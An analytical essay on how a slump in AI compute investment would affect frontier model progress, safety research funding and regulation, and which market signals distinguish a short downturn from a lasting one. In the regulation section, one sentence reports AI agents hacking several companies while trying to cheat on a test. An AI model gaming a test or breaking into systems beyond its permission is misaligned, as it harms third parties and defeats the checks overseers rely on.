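To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but not in algorithms. They used two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers trained several sizes of model in nearly the same way. They compared each model's training compute with its horizon, which they estimated mostly from its scores on standard tests. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after they allowed for Meta having trained its larger Llama models on no more text than its smaller ones. They estimate that doubling the training compute makes the horizon 37% longer.

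This evidence is limited because it covers two model families, and the largest models fell somewhat short of the line. If returns to compute do diminish, the forecast has longer delays, and models that can do week-long tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

The main forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than the old trend implies.

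Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the required growth has to happen after the slowdown. If horizons grow at a third of their old speed once compute growth slows, a milestone due one year after the slowdown arrives two years late, and one due three and a half years after it arrives seven years late.

OpenAI was projecting slower growth in compute, and a slump could slow it much more. In the earlier examples, the world's AI capacity grows 2.7-fold in three years on a plateau and 1.4-fold in a lasting downturn. According to the model, if a lab's share of that capacity stayed constant, its horizon would grow about 2.4-fold on the plateau and 1.4-fold in the lasting downturn, compared with 35-fold on the old trend. If the lab tripled its share during the plateau, its horizon would still grow only about sixfold.

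### What METR found at Anthropic

Since 2024, horizons have grown faster than the earlier trend of doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 update, puts the new pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. In the spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that take people about 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. Even at the old pace, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to a working month in about two years, earlier than the 2029 date Whitfill and colleagues gave for uninterrupted growth. But these measurements are uncertain because the newest models solve some of the hardest tasks in METR's set. Lee reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

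In the model, horizon growth can speed up only if compute growth does. The writer Benjamin Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this might have happened with Mythos, whose jump might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain.

METR later got better evidence by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff between August and October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was sure that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It roughly estimates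 that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The finding is evidence against a fixed link between compute growth and progress, but it doesn't show that compute no longer matters. Anthropic made faster progress while its compute kept growing, and nobody has seen what would happen if that growth fell sharply. METR also saw no major bottleneck, including compute for experiments, that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

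Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, so it had a reason to welcome a report of rapid progress. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In informal polls, staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

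The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, which may be where AI has improved most. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic had not published comparable figures.

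### Can AI researchers replace missing chips?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that only experimental compute limits the discovery of better algorithms, so adding researchers, human or artificial, would not speed it up. Under this assumption, software progress cannot sustain itself through AI finding better algorithms that produce better AI without more chips. They acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before any such process begins.

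Another version of the model gives research labor two thirds of the weight in producing new algorithms and compute one third. If staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, total research labor, human and AI, would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to keep horizons on their old path. If compute stopped growing, labor would have to grow about 28-fold a year. AI could conceivably supply the sevenfold growth for a while, but 28-fold is much less plausible. AI systems doing research also need chips, so a compute shortage would limit how many could run.

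*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Whitfill and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback loop that the earlier paper left out. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a figure of about 9%, which has been rising.

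At 9%, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. If extra compute improves algorithms by 1%, better AI then adds about 0.6%, that gain adds another 0.36%, and the total approaches 2.5%. A loop like this would make progress much faster, perhaps by more than the doubling METR measured at Anthropic, but it would only amplify the effect of more compute and staff. If compute and staff stopped growing, progress would gradually slow. Above 15%, progress would speed up even with a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate in September, before METR's report, so it may be too low.

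The effect of a slump also depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, reached opposite answers with two methods. In their baseline estimate, research labor substitutes easily for compute. When they accounted for experiments growing with the largest models, labor and compute became strong complements, so that more of one was of little use without the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes how better algorithms could get around a fixed stock of chips by letting each chip do more AI research. But researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's work, so doubling research effort produces less than double the progress.

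AI agents working alone have so far shown only modest research ability. In a 2026 test, METR gave six models up to $10,000 per attempt to speed up the training of a small language model, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to a few minutes or less. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while people typically spent $2,500 of their time for each 1%. Newer models would probably do better, and the test didn't cover using AI as an assistant, which is how Anthropic's staff mostly use it. METR also included the cost of experiments and of running the AI in its comparison, so lower chip rents would make AI agents better value for research.

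Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, argues in *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?* that "we're done with AI winters" because AI does so much AI research. That would be true if the loop had passed the 15% threshold. The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI labor would shorten the delay from a slump but not remove it.

### What the labs would cut and what they would keep

In an April 2025 comment on the forum post *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Vladimir Nesov argued that a slowdown would mostly hurt cloud companies. Labs can quickly cut their spending on training and research, but data centers for running finished models cost far more and need years of use to pay for themselves. The resulting surplus would make compute cheap, which might offset the labs' losses. Nesov thought losing the support of the technology giants was a greater danger to the labs.

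The labs have since become less flexible. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, so it can cut research spending quickly only if it can leave those contracts or use the chips to serve paying customers. Cutting research would also slow progress, because new algorithms come from experiments.

A lab could hide the damage for a while, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to the final training of its products and 90% to experiments. A lab with that split could double the compute for its largest training run by moving a ninth of the chips it uses for experiments. Its next model would still improve on the last one, and the loss of new algorithms would show up later.

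A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* expects a surviving company such as Google to be able to choose among failed rivals' researchers and nearly finished data center sites. The commenter estimates that a lab needs only $40–80 billion of yearly revenue to pay for the next large step in training by about 2030. Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $68 billion is already in that range. The commenter thinks a burst bubble might leave training compute up to three times lower than in the optimistic case. A gap of that size equals about one year's growth in the world's AI capacity at the recent pace, but it would take longer to close if growth had slowed.

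Todd agrees that AI capabilities would advance much more slowly if investment in compute fell significantly and stayed down. But past orders have locked in a lot of growth, so a cut might take a couple of years to affect progress, and by then new advances might have brought investors back. He originally thought investment might mostly survive a fall in share prices because hyperscalers have steady revenue, but conceded that this had become less plausible as more of the spending relied on debt.

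A short slump could therefore end before it had much effect on frontier models. But slow progress could prolong a slump. Another commenter on the forum post describes a cycle in which models stop improving quickly, investors withdraw, labs cut costs, and models improve even less. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street studying METR's chart for signs that the boom is fading, and companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars in the hope of keeping the chart's line rising. This cycle is less likely to start if AI-assisted research keeps AI improving through a slump.

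### More time, but less money for safety research

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* describes the main reason safety researchers might hope for a crash. If language models turn out not to lead to AI that matches people across most tasks, there will be more time to prepare for such systems, and today's models will still be available as research tools. But the post also says that AI could transform the economy without earning its makers enough. A slump of that kind would be weak evidence of how close dangerous systems are, and a surviving lab could build them on cheap chips. Some of the post's evidence for a bubble is out of date, such as its claim that the best models were improving only slowly outside coding.

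A slump could cut funding for safety research quickly, but would probably take longer to slow frontier progress. Share prices can halve in months, which would reduce what donors with AI shares could give, whereas Todd estimates that lower investment might slow progress only after a couple of years. In a temporary downturn, safety groups could therefore lose their grants and gain almost no extra time for research.

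Cheap compute would make up for only part of that, because many small projects already spend more on staff than on chips. Studying the strongest models also depends on the labs' cooperation. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's work at Anthropic involved about 15 interviews with key staff and frequent meetings with two researchers who knew the subject best. NDTV reports that METR takes donations and no payment from labs. It does, however, rely on them for access and free use of their models. A lab short of money might decide it could not spare the staff.

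Labs might also cut their own safety teams or take fewer precautions. Luisa Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes how competition already works against caution. Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Rodriguez also reports that OpenAI made the costly decision to pause its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to improve security and run more safety tests. A lab with falling revenue would find such a pause harder to afford. But a slump that left fewer labs would reduce the pressure to race. Remmelt's *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* notes that even during the boom, OpenAI closed its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people.

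Remmelt also worries that the remaining researchers would use the cheap chips to invent more efficient designs. Knight Lee, another participant in the discussion, points out that researchers from bankrupt companies would find work elsewhere and keep their influence. They would be easier to watch if a few large companies hired most of them than if they spread out to small firms, because outside evaluators visit only a handful of labs.

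### Support for AI rules after a crash

Remmelt expects a crash to make labs easier to regulate. Executives short of money and attention would struggle to resist coordinated efforts to restrict their labs, while journalists turned against the industry and the public grew angry about wasted money. But Remmelt also expects people to ridicule warnings about powerful AI then, so new rules would need a broad coalition of people harmed by AI today, including artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists and families targeted by deepfakes, with whom safety researchers have few ties.

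*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* also predicts ridicule. Once AI companies have used the danger of their products to raise money, a crash would make talk of risk look like salesmanship. Funders and journalists would move on, and talented young people would avoid the field. The post advises safety researchers to point to harm AI is already doing, such as manipulating users, and to work with the ethicists who study it.

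Michael Burry was already making the salesmanship argument in September 2026. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the heads of other labs called for slower AI development, Burry described the push as "self-serving", according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*. He argued that a slowdown would protect established labs from cheaper rivals, and that warnings of extreme danger also advertise how powerful a product is. More people would probably believe this if AI companies' shares collapsed and their products looked less powerful than the companies had claimed.

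Knight Lee expects less change in opinion, because AI companies would probably not all fail at once, stronger companies would buy any that failed, and people would keep using AI. Lee expects most of the outrage to come from investors, who are used to losing money on risky bets.

Recent public concern also rests on events that a crash would not undo. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* describes how AI safety reached national news in September 2026 after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. It suggests that the public paid attention this time partly because AI had solved a famous mathematical problem and AI agents had hacked several companies while trying to cheat on a test. Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a ban on superintelligence. By December, two thirds of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, according to Rodriguez.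 Rules that respond to hacking by AI agents don't depend on investors' faith in AI profits, so they could probably survive a crash better than rules based on forecasts of superhuman systems.

Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report, so lawmakers can see the evidence the company removed. A subpoena would be just as useful in a slump, when a lab's revenue could fall while its unreleased models kept improving.

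## Which signs tell a short slump from a long one

How much a slump would slow frontier models, and whether a university could plan around cheap compute, depend on how long the slump lasts. It can take two years to see that a slump was temporary and five to be sure it was lasting, but lenders, labs and universities sign contracts every month. They can work out early what started the slump, then judge whether each new figure fits a short slump better than a long one.

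### Finding the cause

Rents, credit terms and use each have several possible explanations, so none alone identifies the cause of a slump. A lower rent can mean that customers want less compute, or that suppliers have installed more than customers need. Credit can tighten for reasons that have little to do with the supply of compute or the demand for it. Feeley notes that life insurers are the main lenders in private data center deals, and that American insurance rules make them hold roughly nine times as much capital against a single-B bond as against an A− bond. A neocloud whose rating slips can therefore lose those lenders even while customers are renting every chip it owns. Loan terms may also depend more on who guarantees the loan than on rents. According to SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan*, most banks still rely on a strong company's backing because they know little about the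 compute market.

Together, the three signs help distinguish a short slump from a long one. "Use" here means the total GPU-hours that customers rent, which can keep growing while some chips stand idle.

| Rents | Credit | Use | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Open | Flat or shrinking | Demand shock |
| Falling | Open | Still growing fast | Surplus, because capacity has outgrown healthy demand |
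| Rising | Tightening | Close to the limit of capacity | Financing shock |
| Rising | Open | Close to the limit of capacity | Supply shock |
| Falling | Tightening | Growing more slowly | A demand shock that frightened lenders, or a financing shock that reached customers |

When compute rents fall and credit tightens at the same time, the order of events helps show the cause. If customers slowed their buying before lenders withdrew, the lenders were probably reacting to weak demand. If lenders withdrew first, start-ups may have lost their funding and then bought less compute.

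Rising rents favor existing owners. Before CoreWeave's November results, Brett Knoblauch of the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald argued that the company could therefore gain if the midterm elections slowed data center construction, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Climbs 8% After-Hours* (2026).

Which signs show how long a slump will last also depends on its cause. A financing shock lasts until lenders return. Feeley would become less pessimistic if H100 rents recovered for a sustained period, restoring the collateral's value, or if life insurers went back to buying risky data center bonds at lower yields. A supply shock lasts until companies get permits and power. In both cases investment can stay low for years while rents are high, so high rents do not rule out a lasting downturn. A slump caused by weak demand is harder to judge, because no lender or regulator can end it.

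### The signs and how each can mislead

The predictions below assume that weak demand or a surplus caused the slump. After a financing or supply shock, the rows on rents, futures and use are much less informative, because rents can stay high however long the slump lasts.

| Sign | Temporary downturn | Lasting downturn | How early it moves | Where to find it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
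| Rents on older chips | Dip, then steady | Keep falling toward the running-cost floor | Weeks | SemiAnalysis, Ornn | New chips push old rents down even in a boom |
| Long contracts against spot prices | Long rents fall less than spot | Long rents fall as much as spot | Weeks to months | SemiAnalysis for subscribers, company filings | Customers and chips differ by contract length |
| Futures on GPU-hours | Prices for later years hold up | Prices for every year sink | Days | One exchange in the EU so far | Few trades, and chips lose value with age |
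| Contract renewals | Customers renew old chips at similar rents | Customers leave at the first exit date | Months | Filings and leaks | A customer may be moving to newer chips |
| Share of chips in use | Falls, then recovers as rents drop | Stays low after rents drop | Days | No public series | Owners hold chips back for better offers |
| Tokens processed and paid for | Use grows, and spending pauses | Spending stays flat for a year or more | Weeks | Ramp, daily token-price indexes | A price war cuts spending while use rises |
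| Lab and cloud revenue growth | Slows, then recovers | Stays below the growth of capacity | One quarter | Quarterly results | New machines raise revenue even at poor returns |
| Next year's capex guidance | Companies move spending to later quarters | Companies cut it two years running | Up to a year late | Quarterly results | Follows contracts already signed |
| Chip and memory orders | Buyers postpone deliveries | Buyers cancel, and suppliers shelve factories | Months before capex | Nvidia, Dell, memory makers, TrendForce | Buyers over-order in a shortage |
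| Accounting lifetimes and write-downs | Little change | Shorter lives and large write-downs | A year or more late | Annual reports | Managers choose the lives |
| Gains from larger models | Continue, and customers pay for them | Shrink, or customers stop paying for them | Irregular | METR, Epoch AI | Tests measure ability, not willingness to pay |

### Prices now and prices for later years

An owner who signs a three-year contract gives up the chance to rent out the same machines month by month, so the gap between long and short rents depends partly on where people expect rents to go. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects annual prices per megawatt of capacity from company disclosures. CoreWeave's three- to six-month contracts paid about $40 million in the third quarter of 2026. Recent three-year contracts at IREN, another neocloud, paid a little over $20 million, and various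 five-year contracts paid between $9.7 million and $18.7 million.

At $20 million a year, a three-year contract brings in $60 million. An owner who starts with a six-month rental at the $40 million rate collects $20 million, and then needs an average of $16 million a year over the remaining two and a half years to match that. So an owner who prefers the three-year contract either expects rents to fall by about 60% or will accept less money in exchange for certainty. Certainty has value partly because it can lower borrowing costs. IREN borrows at about 7.1% to build for Microsoft and at 9% to build for weaker customers. The 60% is not a forecast, because the contracts cover different chips and companies may count megawatts differently.

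Changes in the gap between short and three-year rents are more useful than its size. If short rents fall and three-year rents hold, customers think the shortage is ending but still expect to need the machines. If three-year rents fall by as much, customers expect to need less in later years too. A contract's exit terms can also matter more than its end date. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google run to 2029, but they have 90-day exits, so in practice the labs decide every few months whether to stay.

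Rents on older chips also fall as new generations spread, and CoreWeave (2026) says its first Rubin machines process 4.8 times as many tokens for one customer as the previous generation did. A fall in rents on old and new chips together is therefore a better warning than a fall on older chips alone. SemiAnalysis considers one-year contracts the most sensitive gauge, because their buyers are mainly customers outside the big labs and large buyers who have run out of capacity elsewhere. Its hourly composite could register a crash later because, according to SemiAnalysis, the software rejects implausible price jumps and temporarily reuses a source's last price when that source stops reporting.

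Futures prices would be the most direct evidence of what people expect. A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date, so prices for 2027, 2028 and 2029 would show when traders expected rents to recover. These prices would still need correcting for the chip's age. If an H100 rents for $2.77 now and its rent normally falls 20% a year, a price of $1.42 for three years ahead implies no slump. CME Group, the Chicago exchange company, planned H100 and B200 contracts reaching up to 36 months ahead, according to Al Bayan (2026). Those would cover a two-year temporary downturn but not a five-year lasting one.

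CME planned to start trading compute futures on October 5, according to Dina's *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (2026). In August the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) asked for public comment instead. It worried that rents come from private deals nobody reports, and that compute may be too varied and too thinly traded for futures, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives* (2026). CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, objected to the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product, according to Bautzer's *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (2026). The CFTC then extended the review by at least 60 days, so trading cannot start before early 2027, according to udn, which cites the Financial Times.

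The first futures on GPU rents came from Europe. On December 3 Compute Desk (2026), a company that publishes GPU rent indexes, announced futures on an exchange in Cyprus that settle in cash against its indexes for the H100, H200, B200 and B300. It builds the indexes from private deals for large reserved blocks, so they are closer to what labs pay than posted hourly rates are. But only professional members of the exchange can trade, and prices from its first days would reflect the views of very few traders. In 1999 traders tried to create a similar market for internet bandwidth, but its quality varied too much for them to agree on a standard, and the effort ended when its backer Enron collapsed, Al Bayan reports.

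### Use, tokens and revenue

The share of hourly rental chips in use changes before their price does, but nobody publishes that share for the whole market. The closest substitute is what sellers say. According to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026), CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts in November that the company could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers but was choosing to hold some back. Outsiders can't tell whether an idle chip is being held for a better offer or has no buyer.

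Token use and spending on tokens can move in opposite directions. If the price of a token halves and customers use 60% more of them, spending falls by 20%. The extra use helps keep chips busy, but the lower spending makes it harder for labs to pay for them. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* tracks the price daily, but an analyst also needs the volume to calculate spending.

In the autumn of 2026, token prices dropped and use rose sharply, while spending grew much more slowly, according to Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026), citing Axios. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, said companies no longer needed to spend as much because a fairly cheap model could now do a lot of work.

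The heaviest users slowed their spending first. Other companies may follow as they also learn to spend less, in which case the slowdown will last. Or the heaviest users may have overspent and be cutting waste. Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* (2026) reported in June that Uber had used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months and was limiting what employees could spend. In a KPMG survey that Axios cites, only 26% of 204 executives said they could fully see what AI cost them to run. If exhausted budgets caused the slowdown, spending should jump in January, when many companies start new budgets. If it does not, Kharazian's explanation becomes more likely.

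Revenue growth should also be split into price and volume, because fast growth can come from adding machines that barely repay their cost. CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue was 168% higher than a year earlier, and the company raised prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter. The short seller Jim Chanos calculated that its yearly revenue per megawatt in operation had fallen to $9.2 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). Revenue per megawatt can fall while prices rise because older long contracts do not reprice and new sites may earn little in their first weeks. Chanos profits if the shares fall, but dividing the quarter's annualized revenue by CoreWeave's reported capacity gives about the same figure. Cape Fear Advisors puts the cost of building a megawatt at $43–57 million, or $8.6–11.4 million a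 year over five years before power, staff and interest.

Gains from larger models are a slower sign of whether a slump will last. If most customers stop paying extra for the best model, as the economist Jason Furman expects, higher test scores will not help its builders pay for the next one. The price gap between the best models and good ones is worth watching alongside METR's and Epoch AI's measurements.

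### Orders, accounting lifetimes and write-downs

Companies order chips and memory months before they pay for them, so orders change before capital spending does. Orders also overstate demand. A company that needs 1,000 servers and fears a shortage might order 1,000 from each of two makers, then cancel one order when supply improves. Its orders halve, though it still needs 1,000 servers. TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* describes the same behavior in applications for power. British requests for grid connections rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, and data centers accounted for at least 80 gigawatts of that.

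Suppliers' own investment is harder to fake. A memory factory takes years to build, so a maker that approves one is betting on demand several chip generations away. Memory makers also have reason to be cautious after 2023, when prices plummeted and SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.73 trillion won. If they shelved new factories during an AI slump, that would be stronger evidence of a lasting downturn than a wave of cancelled server orders.

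Sales figures can stay high for a while because the seller is lending to the buyer. Nvidia's customers owed it $81 billion on October 25, according to Perera, more than 60% of the revenue it forecast for the following quarter. One figure doesn't establish a trend, but if the amount owed keeps growing faster than sales, Nvidia's revenue will overstate what its customers can afford.

Accounting lifetimes are the last sign to change, and they sometimes change in the wrong direction, as when Nebius lengthened its servers' lives soon after two years of falling rents. Cutting the life of $1 billion of servers from six years to four raises the yearly depreciation charge from $167 million to $250 million without changing the cash they bring in. Write-downs are better evidence, because a company has to make one when it no longer expects an asset's future income to cover its recorded value. If several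 hyperscalers wrote down chips less than two years old, that would imply they expected low rents for the rest of those chips' lives, though rents would already have fallen by then.

### Why share prices and capex guidance are poor guides

Share prices react quickly, but to almost everything. On one day in June 2026 the Nasdaq 100 fell 3.3% and the memory maker Micron lost 13.2%. Axios reported that Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence estimated demand for compute at five to ten times supply at the time, and chip rents reached new highs that autumn. CoreWeave's shares lost about 42% in the month before its November results and jumped nearly 20% the morning after. By November 27 they stood at $44.15, lower than before the results, according to Waters. The five-year outlook for compute is unlikely to have changed that much in under three weeks.

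A sign is useful only if it is more common in one kind of downturn than in the other. Suppose AI shares fall sharply in 95% of lasting downturns and 80% of temporary ones. A sharp fall would then raise the odds of a lasting downturn versus a temporary one by only about 20%.

Capex guidance has the opposite fault of changing too late. In June 2026 no hyperscaler had given formal guidance for 2027 in a securities filing, but Wachter and Wachter could still estimate the five American companies' 2027 capex at $1.09 trillion, largely from signed leases, customer contracts and supply agreements. Moody's forecast a similar sum five months later. Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, so part of what it announces for 2027 will reflect decisions made in 2025.

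The value of new leases signed each quarter and plans for the year after next change sooner than spending guidance for the coming year. If contracts already cover four fifths of next year's spending, a company that cuts everything else by 40% lowers its guidance by only 8%. Higher prices can also raise guidance, and udn reports that memory and storage costs are part of the reason Microsoft expects its capex to grow faster in the first half of 2027.

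### Turning signs into odds

To combine the signs, an analyst needs a ratio for each one: the chance of seeing it in a lasting downturn, divided by the chance of seeing it in a temporary one. A ratio above 1 favors a lasting downturn. The rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is:

new odds = old odds × ratio of the first sign × ratio of the second sign × …

Suppose spending has started to fall and the analyst begins with even odds, 1 to 1. Three-year rents drop as fast as short ones, which the analyst thinks is twice as likely in a lasting downturn. Customers renew their contracts for old chips, which is half as likely. Buyers cancel chip orders instead of postponing them, which is three times as likely. The odds become:

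1 × 2 × ½ × 3 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The starting estimate matters as much as the signs do. An analyst who began by giving a lasting downturn a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, would reach only 43% with the same evidence.

Multiplying the ratios works only if the signs are independent, meaning that in a slump of either length, seeing one does not make another more likely. Often they aren't. If one large lab abandons its plans, three-year rents fall and chip orders disappear for the same reason. Suppose that once three-year rents have fallen, buyers go on to cancel orders in 90% of lasting downturns and in 75% of temporary ones. The ratio for cancellations is then 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, instead of 3. The odds become 1 × 2 × ½ × 1.2 = 1.2, so the probability of a lasting downturn is 55%, down from the 75% we get by counting the lab's decision as two separate signs.

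Rent indexes make it easy to count the same evidence more than once, because Ornn, Silicon Data and SemiAnalysis largely describe the same market. If all three report lower rents and an analyst gives each a likelihood ratio of 2, even odds rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. Counting the three as one sign gives 67%.

The eleven signs therefore amount to about four separate pieces of evidence. Rents, futures, renewals, the share of chips in use and write-downs all depend on the rental market. Tokens and revenue depend on customers, while guidance and orders depend on contracts companies have already signed. Gains from larger models depend mostly on research, although a slump would eventually slow them.

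### What the signs showed in early December 2026

Capex had not fallen, so the signs can only suggest which kind of slump would be more likely if one followed. The figures on the cause most closely match the table's last row. Rents on the newest chips slipped from mid-October, and lenders drew back from neoclouds in the same weeks. But businesses' spending on tokens had almost stopped growing in August, when credit was still easy. Waters reports that the debt of Nscale, a British neocloud, grew from $137 million to $5.5 billion between the end of June and the end of September. So lenders probably did not start the slowdown. Since customers were still using far more tokens, a surplus of chips is a better description than a collapse in demand.

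Several signs pointed to a short slump, though nearly all of them predate the November fall in contract rents. CoreWeave said rents on its A100, H100 and H200 GPUs rose 30–50% from the second quarter to the third, according to Gulf News. It also renewed some A100 contracts for three years on terms it would normally give for one, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Its backlog of signed business grew from $104.2 billion to $132.5 billion in three months, although that figure includes the company's own estimates and depends on it delivering the capacity. Dell's quarterly revenue from AI servers reached $22 billion, up 291% in a year, according to DoNews (2026).

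The evidence for a long slump is newer and less certain. Rents on some three-to-five-year leases fell in the autumn, and these prices depend most on expectations for later years. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" at the end of November. Waters, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic may give up about 50,000 H200s at SpaceX, and that Microsoft chose not to renew a deal with Oracle and was reducing its list of neocloud suppliers. But Microsoft was also building more of its own capacity, so some of its demand was moving rather than disappearing. Anthropic supplied nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, according to IT之家, so one lab's change of supplier could look like a change in the whole market. Elon Musk says that SpaceX's average rent per GPU is still rising.

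Construction could make a surplus worse. In the SemiAnalysis study *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) counted more than 24 gigawatts of data centers due in 2027 and in an advanced stage of building on just 40 campuses. They also counted $1.3 trillion of leases signed in 2026 by mid-October. They expect 50 gigawatts to open in 2027, about twice what the investor Brad Gerstner expects. The construction and leases make a fall in spending during 2027 less likely, but if customers do not increase their spending again, a great deal of new capacity will arrive while rents are already slipping.

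Important figures are missing:

- No public series shows what share of chips customers are renting.
- No public figure shows how many chip orders buyers have cancelled or placed twice.
- The only futures market had just opened.
- Companies had not yet published the annual accounts in which write-downs would appear, and Nvidia's quarterly filing was late.
- The main public indexes do not price large linked clusters separately.

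The available data settle little, as a rough update shows. Each sign gets a ratio, with values above 1 favoring a lasting slump. The ratios are judgments, since there is no past AI slump to measure them from. The rental market gets 1, because older chips and multi-year leases point in opposite directions. Customers' slower spending gets 1.5. Orders and guidance get 0.8, close to 1 because they follow old contracts. Models get two thirds, because they were still improving fast even though a price war was shrinking what customers paid per token. Multiplied together, the ratios turn even odds into 0.8 to 1, or a 44% chance that a slump would be lasting. If an analyst trusts the fall in multi-year leases more than the strength of older chips and gives the rental market a ratio of 2, the chance rises to 62%. Those leases are private deals, and the evidence that their rents fell comes from a handful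 of people who were negotiating them.
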